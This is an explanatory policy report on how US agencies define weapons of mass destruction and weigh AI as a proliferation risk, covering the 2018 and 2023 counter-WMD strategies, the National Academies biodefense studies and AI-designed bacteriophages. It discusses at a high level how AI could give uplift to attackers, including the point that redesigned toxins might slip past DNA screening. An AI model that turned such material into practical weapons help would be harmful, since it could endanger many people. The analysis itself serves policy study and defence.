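# How US agencies assess AI as a risk for the spread of weapons of mass destruction

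## What counts as a proliferation risk, and which agencies judge it

In US policy, the term "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) usually means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Proliferation is the spread of these weapons, or of the materials, equipment and knowledge needed to make them, to states or groups that lack them. Counter-WMD is the government's work to prevent proliferation, detect and defeat the weapons, and respond if somebody uses one.

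In the years after ChatGPT's release in 2022, technology leaders warned policymakers that publicly available AI tools might make weapons of mass destruction (WMD) easier to build (Bajema and Zarka, *Revolution or Evolution?*, 2025). Federal agencies have had to decide whether the warnings are right, how the danger compares with older ones such as North Korea's chemical stockpile, and what to do about it. Much of the evidence they use is classified, but the public record shows that they have different ideas of what a WMD is.

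### Competing definitions

The military's definition is among the narrowest. The Department of Defense's (2023) strategy for countering WMD limits the term to CBRN weapons "capable of a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties". It excludes the missile or aircraft that carries the weapon if the two can be separated. A very large conventional bomb doesn't qualify because it isn't a CBRN weapon, and a dose of ricin meant for one person doesn't qualify because its effect would be too small. The administration has called the department the Department of War since September 2025. The U.S. Air Force's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Operations*, a doctrine publication revised under that name, keeps the CBRN-only definition.

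Criminal law defines weapons of mass destruction much more broadly. The main offence is section 2332a of title 18, printed in the U.S. Code's *Use of weapons of mass destruction* (2020). It covers toxic chemicals, biological agents and radiation, but also "any destructive device", which includes ordinary bombs and grenades. It sets no minimum number of victims. The maximum penalty is life in prison, or death if somebody dies. An archived manual for prosecutors, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Use Of Biological, Nuclear, Chemical Or Other Weapons Of Mass Destruction*, accordingly lists the truck bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and of the federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 as WMD attacks.

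Other laws fall somewhere between. Under title 6 of the U.S. Code, the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD Office) takes its definition from a surveillance statute. *War and National Defense*, PolicyRisk's summary of that statute, gives the definition as devices able to cause mass casualties by explosives, chemicals, biological agents or radiation, so explosives count only on a large scale. A definition in title 50 leaves out explosives and sets the threshold at death or serious injury to "a significant number of people". The researcher Seth Carus counted 20 separate government definitions, according to *A Weapons of Mass Destruction Strategy for the 21st Century* (Mauroni, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote.

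A plot that used AI can count as a WMD plot under the FBI's definition but not the Pentagon's. For example, if a chatbot gave someone working instructions for a pipe bomb, a federal prosecutor could call the result a WMD case, while a Pentagon planner would call the bomb a conventional explosive. Mauroni and colleagues complain of the same confusion in older cases. They say the Justice Department and the FBI speak of WMD threats when a lone offender tries to get ricin, which is often just mashed castor beans, even though no mass-casualty attack is plausible.

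An AI model that can supply expertise falls within the broader task of countering WMD, although none of these definitions makes it a weapon. The Department of Defense describes that task as curbing the weapons together with "related expertise, materials, technologies".

### What the label does: fentanyl

On December 15, 2025, President Trump further broadened the term "weapon of mass destruction" to include illicit fentanyl and the core chemicals used to make it. The White House's *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), Executive Order 14367, calls the drug "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" because two milligrams can kill. It also cites the potential for organized adversaries to use fentanyl in large-scale terror attacks, but does not estimate how likely such an attack is.

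The order then directs the Attorney General to pursue prosecutions and longer sentences, and the State and Treasury departments to act against assets and financial institutions. Homeland Security must use intelligence on WMD and nonproliferation to identify smuggling networks. The Defense Department must add fentanyl to its directives on domestic chemical incidents.

The definition of a WMD also determines who can act. The Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General must determine whether the fentanyl threat warrants lending military resources to the Justice Department, consistent with section 282 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which lets the military help enforce certain criminal laws in an emergency involving a WMD. The two officials must agree that an emergency exists. Civilian expertise must also be lacking, and the military's special skills must be necessary to prevent serious impairment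 of enforcement. Even then, soldiers may not ordinarily make arrests or search for evidence. Section 282 does not apply without a WMD, though the military can support counterdrug work under a separate law.

The label may have limited force in court because an executive order cannot amend a statute. Section 2332a still requires a chemical weapon to be "designed or intended" to kill or seriously injure, and fentanyl sold by a dealer who wants repeat customers fits that definition poorly. According to Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?*, possession alone would not bring domestic terrorism charges, because those require an intent such as coercing a population or a government. The commentary also reports that internal resistance stopped the idea in Trump's first term, when the Drug Enforcement Administration and other agencies said they already had adequate tools.

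Brookings also warns that a series of such designations could dilute controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This forecast is reasonable, because WMD plots are very rare and fentanyl dealing is widespread, so an office that gave both the same priority would soon have no time for the plots. Calling fentanyl a WMD also distorts comparisons between threats. Fentanyl has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, so by deaths so far it would rank far above a pathogen that might one day be designed with AI.

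### Controlling things, and controlling knowledge

Counter-WMD policy developed around objects that are hard to get, with nuclear weapons as the model case. According to the U.S. Air Force, the greatest challenge in making a nuclear weapon is acquiring enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large plants, a great deal of electricity and years of work, so outsiders have a chance to notice the effort and block it. Governments license exports of sensitive equipment, inspect facilities and stop suspicious cargo. The military calls its part of this work "pathway defeat," which means putting successive barriers between a would-be proliferator and the ideas, materials and facilities a weapon needs.

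The method never suited chemical and biological weapons as well, because much of the equipment for making them is dual-use, meaning it also has legitimate uses. Ordinary chemical plants can produce many chemical agents, and universities, hospitals and industrial fermenters can produce biological ones. But a weapon-maker still had to obtain precursor chemicals or a live sample of a pathogen, and an inspector could at least look for those.

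Digital biology weakens even that control. *Countering WMD in the Digital Age*, published by War on the Rocks, explains that a pathogen's genome can now be stored as a computer file, which a laboratory can turn back into a virus. Scientists made active poliovirus this way in 2002. A University of Alberta team later assembled horsepox virus from pieces ordered by mail, in six months and for about $100,000. Copying a file costs almost nothing, and there is no cargo to search when it crosses a border. Mauroni and colleagues make the same point about AI software and design files for 3-D printers, which are also dual-use, so interdiction and export controls are less effective.

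AI models are an especially poor fit. The same model could help a pharmacist or a poisoner, depending on the request. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can at least refuse requests and suspend accounts. But if it releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, it cannot recall the copies.

A file alone is not enough to make a weapon. The horsepox team had the skills of working virologists. Bajema and Zarka divide weapons development into five stages (research, acquisition, production, weaponization and delivery) and argue that a proliferator has to master every one. AI helps most with research. The later stages depend on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people gain through practice and can't fully write down. Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI's effect on proliferation is "not yet revolutionary, but rather evolutionary".

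The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, paid for that study, which deserves some weight because it drew on people who advise the government. It took a year and combined interviews, a survey of specialists and a workshop. Bajema and Zarka relied on expert opinion because there are few historical cases to study. The study dates from September 2025, and they warned that rapid progress in AI could soon change the assessment. It is better evidence of what informed people believed than of what current models can do, which requires controlled tests to measure.

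### Three ways AI could matter

Public argument tends to treat "AI" as one danger. There are at least three, with different users and different remedies.

The most familiar proliferation risk is advice from a chatbot. A general-purpose model can explain a protocol, suggest a supplier or help find the fault in a failed experiment. People who know the least have the most to gain. Specialists call this gain uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with the model than with other available sources. A model that repeats a textbook therefore provides little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Many of the experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed doubted that novices would get far. They reasoned that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions is probably unable to carry out the answers. That objection is weaker against a model that can guide a user through each failed attempt,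 and Bajema and Zarka acknowledge that AI can suggest troubleshooting steps.

Biological design tools are a different sort of model, trained on biological data to predict or design molecules or genomes. For example, AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Such tools are more useful to trained scientists, who can judge the output and test it in the lab. The worry is that a capable group could use them to make something worse than nature or earlier programs produced. Chatbot refusals don't address this risk, because a design tool may not work through conversation at all. But a designed sequence has to be made into physical DNA before it can hurt anyone, and the companies that make DNA to order can check what they ship.

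The third route is through state weapons programs. A government can train its own models on secret data, with its own specialists and computers, and use them to improve uranium enrichment, warhead design or the production of chemical agents. The experts in Bajema and Zarka's study thought technically advanced states stood to gain the most from AI. Commercial developers' safeguards do not apply to a model the state built itself, so the remaining tools are intelligence collection and limits on the supply of advanced chips. Even so, the gains may be modest where older methods are already effective, and weapons scientists and AI engineers rarely work in the same institution.

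These routes can combine. A chatbot that operates other software could run a design tool for someone who doesn't know how to use it, which would also expand what less skilled people could do. AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems is a separate problem, because it could make a crisis more dangerous but doesn't help anyone acquire a weapon they lack.

### Weighing the risk

To compare such different dangers, analysts need a common measure. The basic one multiplies three quantities:

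*risk = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × harm if it does*

Where several attempts a year are possible, the expected number of attempts replaces the first term, and the result is an average harm per year. Chatbot advice mostly affects the chance of success, and design tools may increase the harm. The first term depends heavily on intent. Bajema and Zarka argue that the debate neglects intent because much writing on AI and biology focuses on what people could do and leaves out who would want to do it.

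A hypothetical example shows why it matters which term AI changes. Suppose chemical attacks are fairly easy and kill few people, while biological attacks are rare, usually fail, and kill a great many people when they work.

| Invented case | Chemical: attempts × success × deaths | Biological: attempts × success × deaths | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 × 50% × 20 = 10 a year | 0.1 × 2% × 10,000 = 20 a year | Biological |
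| AI raises the chance of success | 1 × 60% × 20 = 12 a year | 0.1 × 6% × 10,000 = 60 a year | Biological |
| AI raises the number of attempts | 4 × 50% × 20 = 40 a year | 0.1 × 2% × 10,000 = 20 a year | Chemical |

In the second row, AI solves technical problems. Biology has more unsolved ones, so its lead grows. The assumption in the third row is that AI mainly persuades people that an attack is within their reach, and that these newcomers pick the easier weapon. Chemical attacks then move to the top, although nobody has become more skilled. Screening DNA orders makes sense in the second row, but in the third the money would be better spent on monitoring sales of precursor chemicals and finding people who have begun to plan an attack.

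The result depends heavily on how skilled the attackers are assumed to be. If the three extra chemical attackers each have only a 10% chance of success, the expected toll is 16 deaths a year, and biology still ranks first. Averages also hide how often attacks happen and how many people each one kills. The biological figure before AI, 20 deaths a year, represents about one catastrophe every 500 years, which an official may reasonably fear more than a steady series of small attacks with the same average.

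It is unclear whether the third row is realistic. The experts in Bajema and Zarka's study mostly thought that AI doesn't change the intent to develop and use biological weapons, and that attackers prefer methods they know. Most attackers can get guns and explosives more easily. But an attempt also requires some belief that it can work, so someone who wants to do harm but had thought a biological weapon was impossible to make might start once a patient and knowledgeable assistant was available. Nobody has good data on how many such people there are.

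### Who does the judging

No single agency assesses every factor in the calculation. Intelligence analysts study intent, scientists in several departments can estimate the chance of success, and health and defense planners model the harm. The table shows the main division of labor, though some of the offices involved have since shrunk or closed.

| Agency | Task |
|---|---|
| Intelligence community | Assesses which states and groups want WMD and how far they have got; gives Congress an annual threat assessment |
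| Department of Defense | Deters WMD use, helps prevent proliferation and prepares forces to fight under CBRN attack; Special Operations Command coordinates the work |
| Department of Homeland Security | Works to detect and prevent WMD attacks inside the country, chiefly through the CWMD Office |
| FBI | Investigates WMD crimes and plots, under the Attorney General |
| Department of Energy | Keeps the government's nuclear weapons expertise in its national laboratories; helps test AI models for dangerous knowledge |
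| Department of State | Negotiates arms control agreements, assesses whether other countries comply and works with allies against proliferation |
| Department of Commerce | Licenses exports of dual-use goods and technology; tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Oversees work with dangerous pathogens, together with the Agriculture Department; prepares the medical response |
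| White House | Sets policy through strategies and executive orders; the National Security Council coordinates the departments |

Coordination has been weak for some time. In 2021 Mauroni and colleagues found limited collaboration between departments and no common approach. They counted at least three counter-WMD strategies: the Pentagon's, one against WMD terrorism and one for CBRN incidents at home. They wanted the National Security Council to write a single strategy and define the term WMD as part of it.

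## The counter-WMD strategies of 2018 and 2023

Defense Department strategy documents help determine what gets staff and money. Richard Johnson, then the Pentagon official for nuclear and counter-WMD policy, explained the process when officials presented the new counter-WMD strategy at the Brookings Institution in October 2023. He joked that anything missing from the strategy documents doesn't exist at the department. The National Defense Strategy sets overall priorities, and narrower strategies apply them to subjects such as WMD. Military planners and budget staff work from those narrower strategies. Troops can't train for a threat without equipment, and the department won't budget for equipment that no doctrine calls for.

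Before a mention of AI in such a document leads to any work, officials also have to rank the threat against others, assign it to an office, and set a budget and a deadline.

### AI as a branch of robotics, 2016

In October 2016, about 100 people from government, universities, industry and nonprofits met for two days at the National Defense University, a Pentagon institution that educates military and civilian leaders. They discussed how emerging technologies might affect WMD. The university's WMD center ran the workshop, with support from the Pentagon office for counter-WMD policy, among others. *The World's Most Destructive Weapons* (2024), the university's history of the center, describes the center's role as studying hard questions that officials seldom have time for.

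Bajema and DiEuliis (2017), in *Peril and Promise*, their report on the workshop, list three questions that policymakers needed to answer:

- What security risks do the technologies create, and how might they help someone acquire WMD?
- What could they do for the people trying to counter WMD?
- How will they affect the existing tools for countering WMD, and what new forms of control are needed?

The center chose five groups of technology to examine: 3-D printing, advanced robotics, nanotechnology, nuclear technology and synthetic biology. Bajema and DiEuliis put AI under robotics rather than in its own group, as the software that lets a machine act with less human control. The speakers on robotics mostly discussed drones.

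The report's discussion of 3-D printing comes closest to today's worry about chatbots. Bajema and DiEuliis argue that a digital blueprint contains some of its designer's expertise, so a person without that expertise could print the object. They cite the blueprint for a plastic gun, which people downloaded 100,000 times in two days before the State Department demanded the file's removal. Copies stayed online. A chatbot raises a similar problem because it can supply knowledge that the user hasn't learned. The limits are similar too, since somebody still has to finish and assemble the printed parts.

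The center also ran a survey that ranked the five groups, which the workshop report doesn't do. *Emergence and Convergence* (Bajema, 2018) reports the results. Respondents scored each group from 1 to 7 on its risk of misuse, which covered how accessible it was, how easy to misuse, how soon misuse might happen and how much harm it could do. They also scored its "governability", or how well governments could control it. Synthetic biology got the highest risk score both for advanced states (5.33) and for terrorists and other non-state actors (just under 4). It also tied with 3-D printing for the lowest governability score, at 3.03, compared with 5.86 for nuclear technology.

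Within robotics, 78% of respondents ranked drones first for risk of misuse. Only 8% chose "strong AI", meaning human-like intelligence, and 4% chose "weak AI", which handles specific tasks. Respondents rated the potential harm from strong AI nearly as high as that from drones, but thought it much less accessible and less imminent.

These numbers are weak evidence about AI. The center invited about 3,500 specialists and received 120 completed surveys. Bajema's 68% response rate is based only on the 176 people who had agreed to take part. Eight respondents were computer or data scientists, and four rated themselves experts in robotics. The questions about how robotics could assist a WMD program covered only weaponization and delivery, such as drones that spread a chemical agent, and the survey had no question about whether software could help with the research.

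In their workshop report, Bajema and DiEuliis conclude that any attempt to control emerging technologies the way governments control nuclear technology is "destined for failure". Nuclear technology began as a military project and has a small, identifiable set of legitimate users. Private companies drive the newer technologies, very large numbers of people use them lawfully, and digital files are hard to contain. Even the nuclear precedent was imperfect, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed laser enrichment of uranium without considering the risk of proliferation. Bajema and DiEuliis wanted WMD concerns to inform technology policy without driving it. They promised a set of policy options at the end of the study, but the university workshop had no authority over any agency.

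### A warning about surprise, 2018

The White House's *National Strategy for Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Terrorism* (2018) deals with terrorist groups and lone attackers, and divides the government's work into eight "lines of effort". The first is keeping dangerous materials away from terrorists. AI comes up in the eighth, "Avoid Technological Surprise".

The White House predicts there that AI will have security implications "beyond our current understanding" and concludes that its potential for harm "merits close scrutiny". It cites the atomic bomb, which the United States used only 13 years after the discovery of the neutron, as a precedent for surprise. It also expects early AI applications to help analysts find patterns in large amounts of data.

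The strategy names other technologies without ranking them. Advances in biotechnology could in theory let one person in a laboratory engineer a pathogen with catastrophic effects. Commercial drones could deliver lethal agents, and new manufacturing processes might make it easier to produce nuclear material unnoticed. The warning about biotechnology is much more specific than the one about AI.

The White House bases its assessment of the general threat on past plots and attacks. Over four decades, terrorists using agents such as sarin and sulfur mustard had killed dozens of people and injured hundreds. Authorities had seized weapons-usable nuclear material outside regulatory control at least 18 times since the early 1990s. The White House also acknowledges that terrorists' efforts had generally been rudimentary and had not caused mass casualties. The strategy gives no case, test or estimate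 for AI, which is unsurprising because it came out four years before ChatGPT.

Two other passages apply to chatbots more directly than the one on AI does. In the first, the White House warns that future threats could come from "reduced barriers to extant technology" as well as from exotic inventions. This is close to what specialists now call uplift. In the second, under the strategy's third line of effort, the White House promises to use all available tools to stop terrorists from getting WMD-related information through the internet and other digital platforms. This promise would give officials a clearer mandate to work on chatbots than the passage on AI would.

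The instructions on AI lack detail. The White House wants the intelligence agencies, the national laboratories and other scientific centers to watch for dangerous trends, and it wants closer work with private companies. It doesn't name a lead agency, set a deadline or ask for a report. It promises "implementation guidance" that will assign responsibilities. Watching for trends was a sensible first task when nobody knew what AI would be able to do, but with no one publicly responsible for it, outsiders could not tell whether it was being done.

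### The Pentagon's priorities in 2023

By then, the Pentagon's own 2014 strategy was due for replacement. The department had written it mainly with terrorists and hostile or failing states in mind. It released the unclassified version of the new strategy on September 28, 2023, ten months after ChatGPT appeared (Department of Defense, *DOD Announces Release of 2023 Strategy for Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2023).

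The new strategy ranks countries. China is the "pacing challenge", the competitor against which the department measures its own forces, and Russia is the "acute threat". North Korea, Iran and violent extremist groups are "persistent" threats. The department sets itself four priorities:

| Priority | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Defend the homeland from WMD attack | Stopping threats abroad, protecting US forces and supporting the civilian agencies that lead at home |
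| Deter WMD use against the United States and its allies | Persuading adversaries that an attack would gain them little and cost them a great deal |
| Enable US forces to prevail in a CBRN environment | Training and equipping troops to keep fighting after an attack, and to recover from it |
| Prevent new WMD threats | Disrupting weapons programs and helping other countries stop proliferation |

AI that helps somebody build a weapon belongs mostly under the fourth, prevention. The Department of Defense calls prevention an important "supporting component" of the mission. One reason it gives for prevention is that a crisis over a new WMD program could divert attention and resources from China.

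The department mentions AI three times. It first says that fast-moving technologies are adding to proliferation concerns, and it names AI alongside others such as nanotechnology and hypersonic delivery systems. Later it lists "big data, artificial intelligence, and genomic modification" as examples of technologies that could significantly influence the CBRN environment. Finally, it says it must use AI, along with fields such as robotics and synthetic biology, "to modernize defensive capabilities". It doesn't explain how AI would help someone make a weapon or mention chatbots.

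This strategy does not formally rank technologies either, but it gives biology the most attention. The department singles out biotechnology as a field in which widely available dual-use tools may erode the barriers to proliferation. One of the six "ways" it lists of carrying out the strategy is research against future chemical and biological threats. The strategy includes a rough timetable for this work, with investments over the next five years to prepare for the threats of 2035 and beyond, but it sets no timetable and names no lead office for AI.

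The department also gives more specific evidence on state arsenals than on AI. Drawing on intelligence judgements, it says that China probably intends to deploy at least 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030 and that North Korea has up to several thousand metric tons of chemical agents. On AI, it offers only the general argument that a technology with civilian and military benefits can also create new threats.

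The novices whom chatbots could help most are more likely to be terrorists or lone attackers than government scientists. The 2018 strategy was about terrorists but came before these chatbots. By 2023, when the chatbots were available, the Pentagon had turned its attention to states. At the Brookings event, Lynn Rusten of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, and Beth Cameron of Brown University wanted more about terrorism in the strategy. Johnson answered that the department was still very focused on non-state actors, and that the text reflected a new emphasis on states.

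That emphasis is defensible because the military's main job is to deter and fight other militaries, while the FBI investigates plots at home. But it left no one in the Pentagon clearly responsible for the chatbot problem.

### Carrying out the 2023 strategy

Johnson said the department had adopted an implementation plan at the same time as the document. The CWMD Unity of Effort Council, which he co-chaired, would lead the work. The council brings together the Secretary of Defense's staff, the military services and the combatant commands, which run operations around the world. Its tasks included finding gaps in training, exercises and cooperation with allies.

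The plan is internal, so the public can't check whether any of its tasks concern AI. Rusten urged the Department of Defense to release some of it. Cameron found the strategy too thin on how to build safeguards into new technologies while scientists are still developing them, and she hoped the plan covered this. She also argued that the department, as a large funder of such technologies, should lead in setting standards for them. That suggestion was practical because a funder can attach conditions to its money without a new law.

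The budget figures officials gave at the event don't show a program on AI misuse. John Plumb, the assistant secretary who presented the strategy, said the president's 2024 budget would add about $812 million for biodefense. Johnson described the same sum as spread over five years, which would be roughly $160 million a year. He tied it to the Biodefense Posture Review, a separate Pentagon document, and said it would pay for early warning, research, intelligence collection, tracking of protective equipment, and training. Some of that research could involve AI, but he didn't list AI misuse as a purpose.

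In a discussion of research, Johnson called AI "the topic of the moment". He said it could help develop medical technologies but might also be used for biological weapons, and he saw possible nuclear dangers too. He said the department was looking at how to protect against such uses, but he didn't name a program, an office or a funding amount. Critics have since argued that counter-WMD budgets in general don't match the strategies.

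The Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction program addresses an older concern by helping other countries secure dangerous materials and stop smuggling. Plumb said it spent over $300 million a year on building partners' capacity. Its staff train border guards and customs officials and support safer laboratories, so Congress can ask how many people they trained and what the money bought. The public strategy gives no basis for asking similar questions about AI.

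### AI in the 2025 National Security Strategy

The Trump administration published its new national security strategy on December 4, 2025 (Pompilio, *Trump Administration Releases 2025 National Security Strategy*, 2025). The *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (White House, 2025) has five priorities, none of which is about WMD proliferation: ending mass migration, protecting rights and liberties, shifting defense burdens to allies, making peace deals, and economic security.

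The White House presents AI mainly as a field in which the United States should lead. It wants American technology and standards in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing to "drive the world forward". It counts AI among the technologies that will decide future military power, and it wants abundant energy to help keep the American advantage. The closest parallel to the 2018 warning is an instruction to the intelligence agencies to monitor technological advances around the world, but it comes in a passage on supply chains and doesn't mention weapons.

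This is a marked change from Trump's first term. In 2018 the White House quoted its National Security Strategy, which said the danger from states and groups seeking nuclear, chemical, radiological and biological weapons was increasing.

The White House says it left many subjects out on purpose, because "to focus on everything is to focus on nothing", so the new priorities don't amount to a finding that the risk has fallen. They also don't cancel work already under way, such as the Commerce Department's tests of AI models. But if higher-level priorities shape lower-level ones, as Johnson described, officials drafting the next counter-WMD strategy have little reason to give AI a higher priority.

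The same White House was far more specific in its fentanyl order eleven days later, which set out what the Attorney General and four departments each had to do.

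## How the National Academies rank biotechnology and AI for the Pentagon

*Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) sorts 12 ways of misusing biology by how much they should concern defense planners. The Department of Defense commissioned it from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the government on science. It gives a more detailed public ranking than the National Defense University's survey, which ranked only broad groups such as robotics, or the strategies of 2018 and 2023, which named worrying technologies without ranking them. In 2025 the Academies followed it with a study of what AI adds to these risks.

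### The 2018 framework

Synthetic biology covers methods of modifying organisms or creating new ones. The Pentagon's Chemical and Biological Defense Program wanted to know which dangers these methods might bring, how soon, and what could reduce them. The National Academies appointed 13 experts from universities, industry, government and nonprofits, including Diane DiEuliis, who co-wrote the report on the 2016 workshop. The panel worked from January 2017 to February 2018. It heard from federal officials and outside scientists, published an early version of its framework and collected comments through an online survey.

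The panel ranked capabilities, such as re-creating a known virus, instead of techniques, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Denton (2018) suggests in *NASEM Report*, an account of the launch briefing, that this may be the study's most influential feature. The choice was sensible because CRISPR has many harmless uses, and an official would learn little about what to defend against from a score for the whole technique.

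Each capability went through four factors:

- **Usability of the technology:** how advanced the necessary methods are.
- **Usability as a weapon:** whether someone could produce and deliver it, how many casualties to expect, and how predictable the results would be.
- **Requirements of actors:** the expertise and resources an attacker would need.
- **Potential for mitigation:** what the government could do to prevent an attack or limit the damage.

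The panel rated its concern about each factor in words such as "medium" or "high". It then compared the capabilities and ranked them.

For example, the panel assessed in situ synthesis, in which gut microbes could in theory be engineered to make a harmful biochemical inside the body. According to Denton, the panel rated concern about the technology medium-high. It rated concern about use as a weapon only medium, because introduced microbes have trouble persisting among those already there. It also chose medium for the requirements of actors, since the work would take a great deal of expertise. But it rated concern about mitigation high, because such a novel attack would challenge the available defenses.

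The panel placed in situ synthesis in the top group. Patrick Boyle, a panel member from the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, said at the briefing that this result had surprised him most. Its four ratings average slightly below medium-high, so the panel seems to have given heavy weight to the difficulty of defense. The panel placed the other two capabilities in the top group mainly because of how usable the technology already was.

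| Relative concern in 2018 | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Highest | Re-creating known disease-causing viruses; making existing bacteria more dangerous; making harmful biochemicals inside the body |
| Moderate to high | Making chemicals or biochemicals through natural metabolic pathways; making existing viruses more dangerous |
| Moderate | Making chemicals or biochemicals through new metabolic pathways; modifying the human microbiome, immune system or genome |
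| Lower | Re-creating known disease-causing bacteria; creating new pathogens |
| Minimal | Human gene drives |

Gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a population as it reproduces, came last in the National Academies' 2018 ranking because an attacker would have to wait for generations of human births. New pathogens ranked low because scientists knew too little about what makes a virus or bacterium viable. AI is most likely to change the judgement about new pathogens, since a design tool might find a workable genome without anyone fully understanding why it works. The panel made a similar point in a list of bottlenecks and the developments that might remove them, published alongside the ranking. It noted that some approaches, such as testing many combinations, could get past a bottleneck with less explicit knowledge.

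The framework assesses whether an attack could succeed and how much harm it might do, but it assumes that the attacker intends harm and doesn't estimate how often anyone would try. The panel also didn't compare synthetic biology with other threats, so an official can use the ranking to choose between two biological dangers, but not to decide whether either deserves more money than defense against North Korea's chemical weapons. The study also excluded attacks on crops and livestock and the benefits of the research.

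The panel recommended that the Department of Defense and its partner agencies use the framework themselves and prepare defenses that work against a wide range of threats. It also wanted the government to look beyond lists of dangerous agents, because an engineered organism may not be on any list.

### What AI adds

A 2023 executive order on AI led the Pentagon to commission the second study, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Its panel had 12 members and held three public meetings between August and October 2024. The panel saw no classified information, and the National Academies say the study is "not intended to be a threat assessment".

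The study is about biological design tools. The panel excluded general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, except as a possible future way of operating those tools. The study therefore left out the most likely source of help for novices, which researchers have since examined in trials with human participants. But it filled a gap, because most earlier risk studies had been about chatbots and there was little experimental evidence on design tools.

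The panel wanted to isolate the uplift due to AI, which it wrote as ΔAI. It treated engineering an organism as a repeating cycle of design, building, testing and learning. AI helps most with design, by proposing candidates and reducing the number that scientists have to try. It doesn't necessarily make the candidates easier to build or test. The panel then assessed three tasks in order of increasing complexity, but it did not rescore the 12 capabilities from 2018.

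The simplest task was designing a molecule such as a toxin. Existing tools could do this and could also redesign a known toxin from different building blocks, possibly in a form that DNA screening would miss. The panel expected any harm to be local because a toxin doesn't reproduce or spread from person to person. Somebody would also still have to make and test it.

For the second task, making an existing pathogen more virulent, the panel thought tools might be able to model a few specific features. The task is difficult because virulence and transmissibility usually depend on many parts of the genome at once, and on the host. Viruses have also had a long time to adapt, so most changes to an RNA virus are likely to affect how well it functions.

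The hardest task was designing a virus from scratch. The panel concluded that no available tool could do this and that no known dataset could train such a tool. It considered this capability the most serious one to watch for, because a designed virus could lead to a threat on the scale of an epidemic or pandemic.

### The importance of missing data

The panel based much of its reassurance on a shortage of data. AlphaFold can predict the shapes of proteins because it learned from about 200,000 structures in the public Protein Data Bank, which researchers had spent decades measuring. Virulence is harder to measure than shape. The National Academies give the example of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. A public repository holds more than 15 million of its genome sequences, but scientists have tested only a small fraction for traits such as the ability to evade antibodies. A model trained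 on the sequences alone would not learn which changes cause which effects.

The panel's best evidence concerns the adeno-associated viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. These viruses can't replicate by themselves, and researchers have relatively good data on which human cells each variant enters. But designers who want to redirect one to a different type of cell still have to generate many candidates and narrow them down over several rounds of experiments. More data would therefore help but might not be enough.

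The panel's argument from chaos theory is less convincing. The panel suggested that the evolution of a new virus might remain unpredictable even with the best AI tools, much as tiny disturbances make weather impossible to forecast far ahead. That may be true over many generations, but a design tool only has to propose some sequences that work in the next experiment, and researchers can discard the rest.

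The panel proposed using data as an early warning because it comes before capability. Its main security recommendation was an "if-then" strategy, which the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) would run. The agencies would set thresholds in advance, and crossing one would trigger a risk assessment and protective measures. For example, if scientists establish clear links between viral sequences and virulence, the agencies should test whether AI models can predict or design virulence. If a model can predictably generate a new virus that replicates, they should assess the risk of weapons development.

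This is more useful than a fixed ranking because it gives officials something to check. It also avoids restricting research based on guesses about the future.

Most of the other recommendations were about using AI for defense. The panel wanted agencies to fund research on infectious agents, disease surveillance and AI-designed medicines, along with a public-private partnership that could start work quickly in an emergency. It also recommended more research on screening DNA orders and urged federal funders to build large, well-organized public biological datasets.

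That last recommendation conflicts with the panel's warning about data. Better data on how viruses infect people would help vaccine designers, but it could also remove the main obstacle to misuse. The panel acknowledged that a risk-benefit assessment might be useful for research on biological agents. It had reason to be wary of heavy restrictions. The National Academies describe vaccine researchers who lost several weeks because AlphaFold 3's developers had blocked work on certain viruses, including mpox.

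### AI-designed viruses

The Academies released the study in March 2025. Six months later, Samuel King and colleagues posted a preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute led the project. The Academies had hired him as a consultant to write their study's appendix on AI models.

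Hie's team used Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. The developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. According to the Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature spark medical hope*, the team then trained the models further on about 14,000 genomes from one family of phages. The team used ΦX174, a well-studied member of that family, as a template.

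The models generated thousands of candidate genomes. The team selected nearly 300 and built 285, of which 16 produced working phages, as reported in Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). Some of these phages killed bacteria better than the natural phage, and a mixture overcame strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to the natural phage. King, Driscoll and colleagues published the final paper, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, in *Science* in August 2026.

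The phage team's work made part of the 2025 study out of date. In the chapter on design, the National Academies had said that AI had not overcome any hurdle beyond designing molecules, but the team had now used AI to produce complete genomes that replicated. The panel had also listed "AI-enabled design of fully replicating infectious agents" as a development to monitor, and this had now happened for viruses that infect bacteria.

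The panel's judgement on designing a virus from scratch has held up better. The panel used "de novo" to mean design without an existing example, and the phage team had one to work from. The biology blogger eukaryote (2026) argues in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* that press coverage exaggerated the novelty. The blogger compares the project to training a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, then asking for a poem about a man who kills an albatross. The comparison is a little harsh, since the Financial Express reports that some designs had as many as 392 mutations compared with the closest natural strain. One differed enough that it might count as a new species.

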